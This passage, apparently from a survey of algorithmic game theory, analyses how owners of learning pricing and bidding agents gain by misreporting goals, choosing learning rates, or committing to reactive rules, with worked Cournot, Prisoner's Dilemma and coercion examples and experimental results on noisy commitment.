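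The row principal can arrange this by telling its agent that the outcome (Top, Left) is worth 5 to it instead of 1. Its agent then prefers Top against Left and Bottom against Right, while the column agent prefers Right against Top and Left against Bottom. The agents keep switching, and their average play approaches the game's only equilibrium, in which the row agent plays Top half the time and the column agent plays Left a quarter of the time. In true payoffs, the row principal now earns 3. As it exaggerates without limit, its earnings approach 3.5, its Stackelberg value.

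The column principal can respond with a lie of its own. If it tells its agent that Top and Left together are worth almost 4 instead of 3, the row agent ends up playing Top nearly all the time. When both principals lie like this, their earnings approach 3 and 4, so both do better than by telling the truth.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove a general version of this. Suppose repeatedly discarding dominated actions leaves a game with a single outcome, and some player would earn more by committing to an action first. If that player can declare any payoffs it likes, telling the truth is not an equilibrium. In the proof, the player declares that its Stackelberg action is best in every circumstance. Its agent then learns to play that action, and the rival's agent learns the best reply.

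The rival's agent only has to see what happens in the game. It doesn't need to know about the lie, whereas Fershtman and Judd's managers had to know each other's contracts before they competed.

The same problem can arise in auctions. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, and bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. But Kolumbus and Nisan found in a companion study that principals gain by misreporting their values to regret-minimising agents that bid for them. In first-price auctions, where a person would normally bid below their true value, principals prefer to tell their agents the truth.

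### Two firms that misreport their costs

When both principals lie, they can also end up worse off. Suppose two firms choose quantities $q_1$ and $q_2$, the price is $1-q_1-q_2$, and each unit costs 1/2 to make. This is Cournot competition again, with $a=b=1$ in Kolumbus and Nisan's notation. If the firms declare costs $x_1$ and $x_2$ to their agents, the agents' average quantities approach the equilibrium for those declared costs:

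$$q_1 = \frac{1+x_2-2x_1}{3}, \qquad q_2 = \frac{1+x_1-2x_2}{3}.$$

The price is then $(1+x_1+x_2)/3$, so the first firm's true profit is

$$U_1 = \frac{(1+x_2-2x_1)\,(x_1+x_2-\tfrac12)}{9}.$$

If both tell the truth, each makes 1/6 of a unit, the price is 2/3, and each earns 1/36, or about 0.028.

Suppose only the first firm lies. With $x_2=1/2$, its profit is $x_1(3/2-2x_1)/9$, which is largest at $x_1=3/8$. Its agent now makes 1/4 of a unit, and the rival's agent learns to cut back to 1/8. The price falls to 5/8, but the first firm sells enough more that its profit rises to 1/32, or about 0.031. The rival's profit falls to 1/64. These quantities and profits are those of the Stackelberg outcome with the first firm leading.

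If both firms lie, each firm's best declaration depends on the other's. The first firm's satisfies $4x_1+x_2=2$ and the second firm's satisfies $x_1+4x_2=2$, so both declare 2/5. Each then produces 1/5 of a unit, the price falls to 3/5, and each earns 1/50, or 0.02.

If each firm can only tell the truth or declare 2/5, the profits, in units of 1/900, are:

| | Rival tells the truth | Rival declares 2/5 |
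|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | 25, 25 | 16, 28 |
| Declare 2/5 | 28, 16 | 18, 18 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. It is also the owners' game from Fershtman and Judd's model, with every number divided by 16. The two games match because a falsely low cost changes an agent's behaviour in the same way that a sales bonus changes a manager's.

When firms have unequal costs, the lower-cost firm can drive its rival out of the market by understating its cost. Suppose one firm's cost is 0.3 and the other's is 0.6. If both declare honestly, the lower-cost firm makes 1/3 of a unit and earns 0.111, and its rival makes only 1/30. If the lower-cost firm declares 0.2 instead, its agent makes 0.4 and the price falls to 0.6. The rival's agent then learns to make nothing, and the lower-cost firm earns 0.12. Kolumbus and Nisan show that lying in these markets never raises the price, so buyers benefit even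 when one firm drives out the other.

In a third class of games, the principals earn the same when both lie to their agents as well as they can as when both tell the truth. In a variant of matching pennies, where one player wants the agents' choices to match and the other wants them to differ, the principals earn 1/5 and 1/3 if both are truthful. Either can gain by lying alone, but when both lie as well as they can, they earn 1/5 and 1/3 again. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that lying by both leaves payoffs unchanged in all two-by-two games of this type.

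### Lying in the Prisoner's Dilemma

A principal that lies about its goal gains nothing in the Prisoner's Dilemma if its rival is honest. Moving first doesn't help in that game, so the theorem about lying doesn't apply, and the rival's agent learns to price low whatever the liar's agent does.

Two liars can do better. Suppose both stations tell their agents that cooperating is the best reply to cooperation, by declaring that a high price against a high price is worth 4 instead of 2. Kolumbus and Nisan do not analyse this case, but it is easy to work out. The agents now play this game:

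| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Price high | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Price low | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both pricing high is now an equilibrium, and so is both pricing low. If the declared value of mutual high prices is $R'$, an agent does better by pricing high whenever the probability that its rival does so is above

$$y^* = \frac{P-S}{(R'-T)+(P-S)}.$$

With $R'=4$, the threshold is 1/2.

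The absence of regret doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach, or whether they reach one. A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is a pattern of joint play in which no player would have gained by playing one fixed action throughout instead. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that when a game has more than one such equilibrium, some no-regret algorithms alternate between two of them forever.

Gradient learners are more predictable. The slope of the declared payoff is now $2y-1$, where $y$ is the probability that the rival prices high. If both agents start by pricing high more than half the time, they converge on the high price and each station earns its true profit of 2. If both start below one half, they converge on the low price and each earns 1. If they start on opposite sides, the outcome can depend on how fast each one learns. A bigger lie makes cooperation easier to reach. With $R'=12$,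 the threshold falls to 0.1, so agents that start by choosing either price with equal probability will cooperate.

Once the agents have settled on the high price, neither station gains by giving its agent its true goal again. That agent would learn to price low, the rival's agent would follow, and both stations would end up with 1. The misinformed agents therefore act much like the flexible lawyers in Kalai and colleagues' divorce example, except that they must learn through play whom they are facing.

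One station can earn more by instead telling its agent that pricing high while the rival prices low is worth 10, and declaring the other payoffs truthfully. This agent then does best by choosing the opposite of its rival's choice, while the rival's agent still does best by matching. In the only equilibrium, the first agent prices high half the time and the rival's agent prices high 90 percent of the time. The first station's true profit is 2.3 and its rival's is 1.1. More extreme lies bring the first station's profit close to 2.5.

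That is the limit, because 2.5 is the first station's Stackelberg value against the rival's misinformed agent, and the agent has only two actions. For any $R'$ above 3, the limit is $3-y^*$. A station can protect itself by lying only a little. If it declares $R'=3.1$, the threshold is 0.91 and a rival can gain at most 0.09 by exploiting its agent. But two agents with this goal reach the high price only if they start by pricing high more than 91 percent of the time. A larger lie lowers that threshold, which makes cooperation easier to reach but lets a rival gain more by exploiting the agent.

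The stability of the cooperation therefore depends on what principals can misreport. If the software lets them enter only the value of mutual high prices, they cannot tell the more profitable lie, and neither station gains by changing its declaration. However, it is also an equilibrium for both to tell the truth, which leaves them with 1 each.

### Pricing against a learner

When many prices are possible, a seller that faces a no-regret agent can gain a lot by leading it, and the agent's owner gains too. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers who enter a market one after the other. The first deploys a no-regret algorithm and keeps it, and the second then chooses how to price against it.

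Production costs nothing, and total demand is 1 at any price up to the maximum price of 1. The sellers choose from $k$ evenly spaced prices, with $k$ at least 20. Whoever charges less gets all the demand, and they split it if they charge the same. A monopolist would charge 1. In the Nash equilibria of the one-round game, no seller charges more than $2/k$, which is close to zero when $k$ is large.

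The main theorem is that if the second seller earns at least as much as it would by choosing prices completely at random, both sellers earn at least a fixed share of the monopoly profit, however large $k$ is.

First, suppose the second seller prices at random. A fixed price of 1/2 would earn the learner at least 1/5 a round. The learner cannot earn 1/5 with a price below 1/5, so it must learn to charge at least that much. The second seller then wins every round in which its random price is lower. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that this earns the second seller at least 6/625 a round, or just under 1 percent of the monopoly profit.

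Now suppose the second seller earns an average of $c$ by any method. It must have charged at least $c/2$ in at least a fraction $c/2$ of the rounds, since otherwise it could not have earned so much. The learner could have charged $c/2$ throughout and earned at least

$$\frac12\cdot\frac c2\cdot\frac c2=\frac{c^2}{8},$$

where the first 1/2 allows for ties. As the learner has no regret, it must earn about this much too.

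These guarantees are tiny, but actual profits can be far higher. If prices are almost continuous and the second seller prices at random, the learner's best price is 1/2, at which the learner earns 1/4 a round and the second seller earns 1/8.

The second seller can do better with a more careful choice of random prices. Suppose its price exceeds $p$ with probability $v/p$, for every $p$ from $v$ up to 1, and equals 1 with the remaining probability $v$. Every price in this range then earns the learner the same amount, $p\times v/p=v$. With a slight adjustment, the second seller can make the learner prefer a price just below 1. The second seller wins whenever it charges less than that, and earns

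$$\int_v^1 p\cdot\frac{v}{p^2}\,dp = v\ln\frac1v .$$

This reaches its maximum of $1/e$ when $v=1/e$, so both sellers earn about 0.37 and buyers pay 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found almost the same figures numerically for up to 200 possible prices. The second seller charges the full monopoly price 37 percent of the time and lets the learner make all the sales in those rounds, which is why the learner keeps its own price high.

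The result does not depend on who moves first. If the learner has no swap regret and the other seller uses its best fixed mixture of prices, neither seller can gain more than a vanishing amount per round by switching to another algorithm. The two algorithms therefore form an approximate learning equilibrium even if the sellers choose them simultaneously.

Two learners do much worse, because Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if both sellers deploy mean-based no-regret algorithms, they end up at the competitive price. The highest price always does worse than some lower one, so both learners eventually abandon it. The next highest price is then the worst one to charge, so they abandon that too, and so on down. The theorem's bound on how long this takes includes a factor of $k^{3k}$ for $k$ prices, which is about $10^{78}$ for 20 prices, but Bichler and colleagues' simulations suggest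 that it can happen much sooner. The result depends on the algorithms being mean-based, since other pairs of no-regret algorithms can keep prices high.

If each seller chooses between a mean-based learner and the fixed mixture with $v=1/e$, the approximate profits are:

| | Rival deploys a learner | Rival uses the fixed mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy a learner | 0, 0 | 0.37, 0.37 |
| Use the fixed mixture | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.30, 0.30 |

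Each seller wants to make a different choice from the other. In chicken this creates a conflict, because the player who leads gets more. Here both sellers earn the same when their choices differ, so they only need to avoid making the same choice.

These results all depend on the market being simple. Real buyers stop buying when prices rise, which would limit the sellers' gains. The sellers in the model also see each other's full probability distribution over prices in every round, and the first seller never replaces its algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues relax one assumption and show that similar results hold when a small price difference shifts only part of the demand, as long as buyers are sensitive enough to price.

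### Does collusion require threats?

Economists usually distinguish collusion from other causes of high prices by looking for threats. Calvano and colleagues, following the economist Joseph Harrington, define collusion as a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes it worthwhile for firms to keep prices high. On this view, high prices without such a scheme would mean that some firm was failing to maximise its profit.

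Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that their equilibrium is a counterexample. The fixed mixture doesn't respond to the other seller's actions, so it can't punish them. The learner only minimises regret. Yet neither seller could earn noticeably more with a different algorithm.

The learner would lower its prices if high ones began to fail, whoever its opponent was and whatever the cause. If the cause was that the other seller had begun to charge less, the learner's lower prices would hurt that seller, so one could say that the learner punishes undercutting in effect. But a rule against algorithms that contain threats could not ban this learner without also banning ordinary learning.

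High prices can also arise when neither seller is optimising well. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, analyse firms that repeatedly estimate demand from their own past prices and sales, ignoring competitors' prices, then charge the price that looks best. When all the firms' prices rise together, each loses fewer customers than it would by raising its price alone, so it underestimates how much its customers care about price. If the firms start with similar prices on the same side of the Nash price, their prices end up above it, sometimes at the monopoly level. This result fits the usual view better, because a firm that understood the market would charge less.

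Regulators could test whether each seller competes, without having to decide whether any seller made a threat. Hartline describes a proposal to require that sellers' algorithms have low swap regret, which regulators could estimate from data. If every seller meets this standard, prices become competitive. In the example above, the learner can pass, but the seller with the fixed mixture fails because it could have earned far more by undercutting the learner's actual prices. Hartline does not say that this seller is colluding. From the outside, a seller that deliberately leads with high prices looks the same as one that charges too much out of ignorance.

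### When one side knows more

To lead a rival's agent well, a principal has to predict its best reply, which requires knowing the rival's payoffs. In *Is Knowledge Power?*, Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024) ask whether a principal that lacks this knowledge can acquire it through play. In their model, a game is drawn at random from a known set, and the principals then choose algorithms to play it repeatedly. One principal knows which game was drawn, while the other gets a hint that is correct with some probability below 1 and otherwise random.

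There is always an equilibrium in which the informed principal's agent plays its Stackelberg strategy in every round and the other principal deploys a no-swap-regret agent. That agent ends up playing the best reply, so its principal has no reason to switch to a different one. The informed principal gets its Stackelberg value, which is the most it can get against a no-swap-regret agent.

The less informed principal has no such guarantee. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues construct an example from two equally likely games. The payoffs below are for the case where the hint is worthless, with the informed player's payoff listed first.

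| | Game 1: Left | Game 1: Right | Game 2: Left | Game 2: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 16, 1 | 16, −32 | 1, 1 | 0, −32 |
| Down | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 0.9, 0 | 0.1, 2 |

The uninformed player's own payoffs are the same in both games, so it can't use them to work out which game it is in. In Game 1 the informed player always prefers Up, so the uninformed player does best by playing Left, which earns it 1. In Game 2 the uninformed player could commit to Right. The informed player would then choose Down to earn 0.1 instead of 0, and the uninformed player would earn 2. The uninformed player's average Stackelberg value across the two games is therefore 1.5.

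No equilibrium gives the uninformed player this much. In Game 2 the informed player earns 1 from Up and Left but only 0.1 from Down and Right, so it prefers to behave exactly as it does in Game 1. The uninformed player can't counter this by always playing Right, because it would lose 32 a round whenever the game was Game 1. For any level of hint accuracy below certainty, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues find games in which the less informed player falls short in every equilibrium.

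In some equilibria, the player does learn which game it is in but can't use the knowledge, because an algorithm that used it would give the informed player a reason to hide the information. If the same information came from an outside source, the player could get its full Stackelberg value.

When neither player is certain at the start which game they are playing, the advantage can shift to the one with the worse hint. That player may learn the game from its own payoff in the first round, while the rival learns nothing from its own payoffs.

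### Which learners principals would choose

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also consider which algorithms principals could choose in equilibrium. A no-swap-regret agent can be part of an equilibrium in every game, because its principal does as well as possible against a rival that plays its Stackelberg strategy.

This isn't true of every no-regret agent. EXP3, a mean-based relative of exponential weights, learns only from the payoffs of the actions it has played. Braverman and colleagues showed earlier that if a buyer uses EXP3 to bid for items from a single seller, the seller can find a strategy that takes almost everything the items are worth to the buyer. A seller not using this strategy would switch to it, and a buyer facing it would switch to another algorithm, so EXP3 can't be part of any equilibrium in this game.

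Two no-swap-regret agents can form a learning equilibrium only if the base game has a Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomises. The Prisoner's Dilemma has such a Nash equilibrium, and two no-swap-regret agents form a learning equilibrium there. Both agents price low, and neither principal could get a payoff above 1 against the other's agent.

If two firms both deployed no-regret agents to play chicken, at least one would replace its agent with a stubborn one, even though the game has two pure Nash equilibria. A stubborn agent gets almost 4 against a no-regret agent. For neither firm to have a reason to switch, both would already have to be earning about 4, but they can earn at most 6 between them.

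## Choosing how fast an agent learns

Owners can still make a strategic choice when they all deploy the same algorithm. Gradient learning is standard in reinforcement learning software, and anyone who deploys it has to set a learning rate, which scales how far the agent moves at each step. Every gradient learner in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma ends up at the low price, but Askenazi-Golan and colleagues show that a firm can do better with an agent that gets there slowly, because a fast one also speeds up its rival.

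### Two gradient learners

Two firms have the payoffs $T > R > P > S$ of a Prisoner's Dilemma. At time $t$, the first firm's agent prices high with probability $x(t)$ and the rival's agent does so with probability $y(t)$. Before the start, each firm $i$ chooses a learning rate $\gamma_i > 0$, which it cannot change later. Let

$$\kappa = P-S, \qquad \delta = (T-R)-(P-S).$$

A firm gains $\kappa$ by pricing low instead of high when its rival prices low, and $\kappa+\delta = T-R$ when its rival prices high. While both probabilities are above zero, they change at the speeds

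$$\dot x = -\frac{\gamma_1}{2}(\kappa+\delta y), \qquad \dot y = -\frac{\gamma_2}{2}(\kappa+\delta x).$$

(The factor of 1/2 appears because each agent's two probabilities must sum to one. It affects only the units of the learning rate.) Both speeds are always negative, so both agents reach the low price in finite time and stay there.

The learning rates therefore affect only what the firms earn on the way down. With a discount rate $r$, the first firm's payoff is

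$$V_1 = r\int_0^\infty e^{-rt}\,u_1(x(t),y(t))\,dt,$$

where $u_1$ is its expected profit at each moment. Multiplying by $r$ turns the total into a weighted average, so it can be compared directly with the profits in the table.

Neither agent anticipates what the other will learn, as some algorithms do. The owners have to think about that when they set the rates.

### A worked example

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues use these profits:

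| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Price high | 8, 8 | −3, 9 |
| Price low | 9, −3 | −1, −1 |

Here $\kappa = 2$ and $\delta = 1-2 = -1$. Both agents start by pricing high with probability 0.9, and the discount rate is 1. The first agent's initial speed is

$$\dot x = -\frac{\gamma_1}{2}(2-0.9) = -0.55\,\gamma_1,$$

and the rival's is $-0.55\,\gamma_2$. If both learning rates are 1, each probability starts falling at 0.55 per unit of time. An agent whose rival has already reached the low price falls at 1 per unit of time, almost twice as fast, because pricing high costs more against a low price.

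With both rates at 1, the agents reach the low price together after 1.20 units of time. If the first firm doubles its rate to 2, its agent starts falling at a speed of 1.1 and reaches the low price after 0.68 units. The rival's agent still starts at 0.55, but its speed, $(2-x)/2$, rises sooner because $x$ falls faster, so it reaches the low price after 1.06 units instead of 1.20.

This matters because the first firm's profit depends far more on the rival's price than on its own. Its expected profit is

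$$u_1 = -1-2x+10y+xy.$$

At the start, lowering $x$ by 0.01 raises this by 0.011, but lowering $y$ by 0.01 reduces it by 0.109. A firm may therefore lose more by slightly speeding up its rival than it gains by reaching the low price sooner.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues calculate that the best reply to a rival's learning rate of 1 is about 0.908. The exact choice matters little, since 0.908 gives the firm 2.518 and a rate of 1 gives it 2.517. A firm whose agent jumped straight to the low price would get only 2.07.

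The rival would then want to slow down too. Numerical evidence suggests an equilibrium in which both firms choose a rate of about 0.479. At that rate, the agents take 2.5 units of time to reach the low price, and each firm's payoff is about 4.29. Each would get 8 if prices stayed high forever, 2.52 if both firms chose a rate of 1, and −1 if prices were low from the start.

### When slow learning is an equilibrium

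If $\delta \ge 0$, each firm's payoff keeps rising with its own learning rate, whatever the rival's rate. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove this and call the case strategic substitutes. A faster agent lowers $x$ sooner, which slows the rival by reducing $\kappa+\delta x$, or leaves the rival's speed unchanged if $\delta=0$. No pair of finite rates is therefore an equilibrium, and if the software has a maximum rate, both firms choose it. This case includes the petrol stations with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, where $\delta=0$ and neither agent affects how fast the other learns.

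If $\delta < 0$, the case of strategic complements, a faster agent speeds up its rival. Slow learning can then be an equilibrium, but only if the firm has enough to lose when its rival's price falls. Let $q = (T-R)/(P-S)$. The theorem requires

$$\frac{T-P}{P-S} > \frac{2(1-q)^2}{2\ln(1/q)-(1-q)(3-q)}.$$

The numerator on the left, $T-P$, is what a firm that prices low loses when its rival switches from high to low. In the worked example, the left side is 5 and the right side is about 3.67, so the condition holds. (The proof also excludes the case where the left side equals a constant of about 2.13.)

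Many ordinary markets may fail this test. In the earlier example, each firm sold 76 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price, at a cost of 10 per unit. If the low price is the Nash price of 32 and the high price is 43, which maximises joint profit, then $T=1{,}210$, $R=1{,}089$, $P=968$ and $S=726$. Since $q$ is again 1/2, the right side is still 3.67, but the left side is only 1. Whatever rate the firms shared, either would gain by learning a little faster. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues expect the condition to hold in markets with capacity limits, loyal customers or tipping points.

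The equilibrium learning rate also depends on the starting probability. The theorem guarantees an equilibrium only in a narrow range of starting probabilities, which begins just above 0.82 in the worked example. The equilibrium rate in that range is finite but very high, so prices fall almost at once. Solving the equations numerically gives a rate of about 1 for a start at 0.85 and 0.479 for a start at 0.9. The theorem therefore proves that firms may not want the fastest possible agent, but the evidence that they would keep prices high for long comes from the numerical example.

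Askenazi-Golan and colleagues also consider moving $\delta$ closer to zero while keeping $P-S$ and $T-P$ the same. If $(T-P)/(P-S)$ is above 2.13, firms choose faster agents. They were holding back mainly to avoid speeding up their rivals, and now their rivals respond less. If the ratio is below 2.13, firms choose slower agents, because pricing high now does less to slow the rival's fall and they have to price high for longer.

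### Why patient firms learn more slowly

Suppose we halve both firms' learning rates and the discount rate. Prices follow the same path at half the speed, but the slower discounting offsets the delay, so the firms' payoffs are unchanged. If a learning rate of 0.479 is an equilibrium when the discount rate is $r=1$, a learning rate of about 0.24 is an equilibrium when $r=0.5$. High prices then last for 5 units of time instead of 2.5. In general, the equilibrium learning rate is proportional to the discount rate.

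More patience lengthens the period of high prices, but each firm's average payoff stays at 4.29. In an ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, sufficiently patient players can cooperate indefinitely because each can punish the other for defecting. These agents don't punish, and they always end at the low price, so choosing a slow agent prolongs cooperation but cannot make it permanent.

### How much depends on the assumptions

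The agents also have to start out cooperating. In the worked example, if both start below 0.82, then whatever learning rate they share, either firm gains by making its own agent learn faster. A slow agent can preserve existing high prices but cannot create them. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues suggest extending the model to let firms choose their agents' starting points as well.

The assumption that firms cannot change their rates is just as important. At the equilibrium rate of 0.479, both probabilities fall from 0.9 to 0.85 in about 0.19 units of time. Firms starting from 0.85 would choose a rate of about 1, so by then each owner would want to speed up its agent. The slow rate is therefore a commitment that owners would be tempted to abandon if they could adjust it at any time. The rival's agent responds to the slow agent's behaviour whether or not the rival knows the rate.

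With more than two prices, learning agents may never reach the competitive price. *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports simulations in which two deep-learning sellers choose from 15 prices. After training, they charge 1.65 on average, between the Nash price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93. These sellers use a different kind of learning, so the number of prices may not be the only cause. In *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), sellers that all use a version of the UCB algorithm also charge more than the competitive price, though they charge less as their number grows.

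The model also assumes that each agent knows exactly how its expected profit depends on its price, but real agents have to estimate this from sales. Baek and colleagues found that firms that ignore their rivals' prices when estimating demand can end up charging too much. Choosing a different learning rate would not correct that mistake. Owners need good information too, because one that gets the sign of $\delta$ wrong may choose a slow agent in a market where a fast one would earn more.

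### Learning quickly and reacting quickly

An agent can react quickly to prices without learning at all. A program that matches every price cut within a minute may follow the same rule for years. Another agent might revise its strategy substantially every week but leave its prices unchanged in between.

Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, study how quickly firms can react. They collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from five large online retailers in the United States. Two could change a price within an hour, one updated its prices daily, and two did so weekly, early every Sunday. In the three days after one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the fastest retailer changed its own price for the same product 0.8 times more than its usual 5.7.

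The slower retailers also charged more for identical products. The daily retailer charged about 10 percent more than the fastest, and the weekly retailers charged about 30 percent more than the fastest. Brown and MacKay found that shipping and distribution costs explained little of the gap, but acknowledged that the retailers may also face different demand.

Their model shows why a slow firm might charge more. Suppose each firm sells $1-p+p'$ units, where $p$ is its own price and $p'$ is its rival's, and production costs nothing. If both set prices simultaneously, each charges 1 and earns 1. Now suppose one firm can react instantly to the other's price. Its best reply to a price of $p$ is $(1+p)/2$, so the slow firm earns

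$$p\left(1-p+\frac{1+p}{2}\right)=\frac{p(3-p)}{2}.$$

The slow firm's best price is 1.5, and the fast firm then charges 1.25. In this Stackelberg outcome, with the slow firm leading, the slow firm earns 1.125 and the fast firm earns 1.5625, so both earn more than when they set prices at the same time. Undercutting is less attractive to the slow firm because the fast firm would respond before the slow firm could win many customers.

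If the fast firm can react only halfway through each period, the prices are 1.2 and 1.1. Brown and MacKay use this case to ask which speeds the firms would choose:

| | Rival is slow | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1, 1 | 1.08, 1.21 |
| Fast | 1.21, 1.08 | 1, 1 |

Each firm would most like to be the only fast one, but would rather be the only slow one than match its rival's speed. If both are fast, a firm would give up as much as 8 percent of its profit to become slower. In this model, a firm may choose to react slowly because that commits it to a high price, whereas in the learning-rate model, a firm chooses to learn slowly because it doesn't want its rival to learn faster.

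The German petrol stations don't fit this explanation well, because their margins rose only when every station in a market had adopted the software. Brown and MacKay suggest that those stations may have colluded or may all have committed to pricing rules. They show that when two firms commit to rules that depend on each other's prices, even simple rules can keep prices above the competitive level.

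Rules that set a price based on a rival's price can also go badly wrong. One bookseller on Amazon set its price for a book at 0.9983 times a rival's, while the rival set its own at 1.270589 times the first's. The price rose to nearly $24 million.

### Forcing a rival to charge more

A firm can raise prices much further if it both reacts quickly and is committed to its pricing rule. Brown and MacKay (2025) call this *coercion* in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*. In their model, only one firm has a pricing algorithm. Its rival maximises only its current-period profit, so the two cannot collude in the usual way.

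In their main example, each firm has no costs and sells $1-0.75p+0.5p'$ units. The table shows what happens when the firm with the algorithm can react instantly, is fully committed to its rule, or both. Each pair lists the algorithm's owner first.

| | Prices | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Commitment only | 1.14, 1.05 | 0.76, 0.82 |
| Instant reaction only | 1.05, 1.14 | 0.82, 0.76 |
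| Both | 1.93, 2.15 | 1.21, 0.76 |
| Perfect cartel | 2.00, 2.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |

With both advantages, the firm commits to charging 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15. If the rival charges any other price $p$, the algorithm immediately switches to its best reply, $(2+p)/3$. The rival could then earn at most 0.76, which it also earns by charging 2.15, so it has no reason to deviate. Buyers are worse off than under a perfect cartel.

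The algorithm's owner needs to commit because it would gain by breaking its side of the arrangement. Once the rival charges 2.15, the owner could charge 1.38 and earn about 1.44 instead of 1.21. As with Schelling's conditional promises, the rival must be able to trust the owner not to do this.

The rival doesn't have to understand the rule. Suppose it uses gradient learning and sees only its own prices and profits. The other firm's algorithm always charges a fraction $\phi$ of the rival's price, and reacts instantly. The rival's profit from charging $p$ is then

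$$p\,\big[1-(0.75-0.5\phi)\,p\big],$$

which is highest at $p=1/(1.5-\phi)$. The algorithm's owner does best with $\phi = 12/13$. The rival learns to charge 1.73, the algorithm charges 1.60, and they earn about 0.87 and 1.07. In a simulation with a somewhat slower algorithm, prices settled after about 20 periods. Two gradient learners setting prices simultaneously would have ended at 1.

Unlike the high prices in the learning-rate model, these can last indefinitely. The rival's agent has finished learning, and a high price is its most profitable choice as long as the other firm keeps its rule. Changing the rival's learning rate affects how quickly its agent reaches that price, provided its steps are small enough for the price to settle.

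Coercion is weaker when the algorithm is slower, its owner is less committed, or there are more rivals. But even with ten rivals, Brown and MacKay find prices 18 percent above the competitive level when the algorithm reacts instantly and its owner is fully committed. The owner's profit always rises with the algorithm's speed advantage, so Brown and MacKay warn that firms may compete to react fastest.

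It is unclear how common coercion is. MacKay told Gelman (2026), in *What's 'algorithmic coercion,' and why is it making things we buy more expensive?*, that the research had not examined which companies use it. The US Federal Trade Commission has accused Amazon of something similar. *Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz, 2026) describes the commission's allegations that Amazon built a tool called Project Nessie to predict whether other online stores would follow its price increases, and that it manipulated those stores' algorithms into charging more. In September 2024, a court refused to dismiss the claim. The alleged scheme depends on how rivals' software reacts to prices, and would work even if that software never learned.

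## What rivals can see of a learning rule

A learning rule can influence a rival in two ways. The rival principal may see the rule before choosing its own agent and choose differently because of it, or the rival's agent may adapt to the first agent's behavior after deployment. In the game of chicken, a stubborn agent makes a no-regret learner yield within a few hundred rounds, even if nobody on the other side knows that the agent is stubborn. But the agent's stubbornness can deter the rival principal from deploying a stubborn agent of its own only if that principal knows about it before choosing.

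A learning rule itself has to be visible only if it is to affect the rival principal's choice. Kolumbus and Nisan's false goals and Brown and MacKay's coercive pricing worked through behaviour alone. The flexible lawyers in the divorce example, however, had to know whom they were facing before they acted.

### A first move seen through noise

*Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in what a rival sees can remove the advantage of moving first. The following game, similar to Bagwell's example, comes from an experiment in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998). A leader chooses a large or normal output, and then a follower chooses a small or normal one. The leader's payoff is listed first, in units of 0.80 Deutschmarks.

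| | Follower: small | Follower: normal |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: large | 6, 3 | 2, 1 |
| Leader: normal | 8, 4 | 4, 6 |

If the firms choose simultaneously, normal output is the leader's dominant strategy. The follower also chooses normal output, and the leader earns 4. If the follower can see the leader's choice perfectly, the leader does better by choosing large output, because the follower then cuts back and the leader earns 6.

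Now suppose the follower sees only a signal of the leader's choice, and the signal is wrong one time in a hundred. Bagwell's argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose there is an equilibrium in which the leader always chooses large output. The follower then expects large output, since in equilibrium each player's expectations are correct.
2. If the signal shows normal output, the follower concludes that the signal is wrong. It therefore chooses small output whatever the signal shows.
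3. The leader can now switch to normal output without changing the follower's reply, and earn 8 instead of 6.
4. The leader would make this switch, so there is no such equilibrium.

If the leader instead always chooses normal output, the follower ignores the signal and chooses normal output too. The leader would then earn 2 instead of 4 if it switched. This is the only equilibrium in which neither firm randomises, and it is the same as when they choose simultaneously. An error rate of one in a million would have the same effect. With no errors, the argument fails at step 2, because a signal of normal output could only mean that the leader had chosen it.

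Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out randomised strategies. If the leader occasionally chooses normal output, the follower has a reason to take the signal seriously again. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate, and suppose the leader chooses large output with probability $1-\varepsilon$. A signal of normal output is then equally likely to be right or wrong, and at those odds the follower earns 3.5 from either reply. In equilibrium it always chooses small output after a signal of large output, and after a signal of normal output it does so with probability

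$$\frac{1-4\varepsilon}{2-4\varepsilon}.$$

This makes the leader indifferent between its two outputs, so it is willing to randomise. Its average payoff is 5.98 at a 1 percent error rate and 5.75 at 10 percent, so noise lowers it only slightly.

The game also has a third equilibrium, in which the leader nearly always chooses normal output. Van Damme and Hurkens's theory of how players select among equilibria picks the one near the Stackelberg outcome, but learning processes may not lead there. *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997) compared several such processes and found only one that always led to the Stackelberg outcome. All the others could end at normal output, and in typical cases they did so even as the noise vanished. According to *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996), small noise can also destroy equilibria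 in which no player randomises when there are more players, but for almost all payoffs it leaves at least one of the original subgame-perfect outcomes nearly intact.

Huck and Müller had students play the game for money, never against the same opponent twice. Leaders wrote their choice on a sticker inside an envelope and then drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the right or the wrong signal on the outside.

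| Error rate | Rounds | Leaders choosing large output, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
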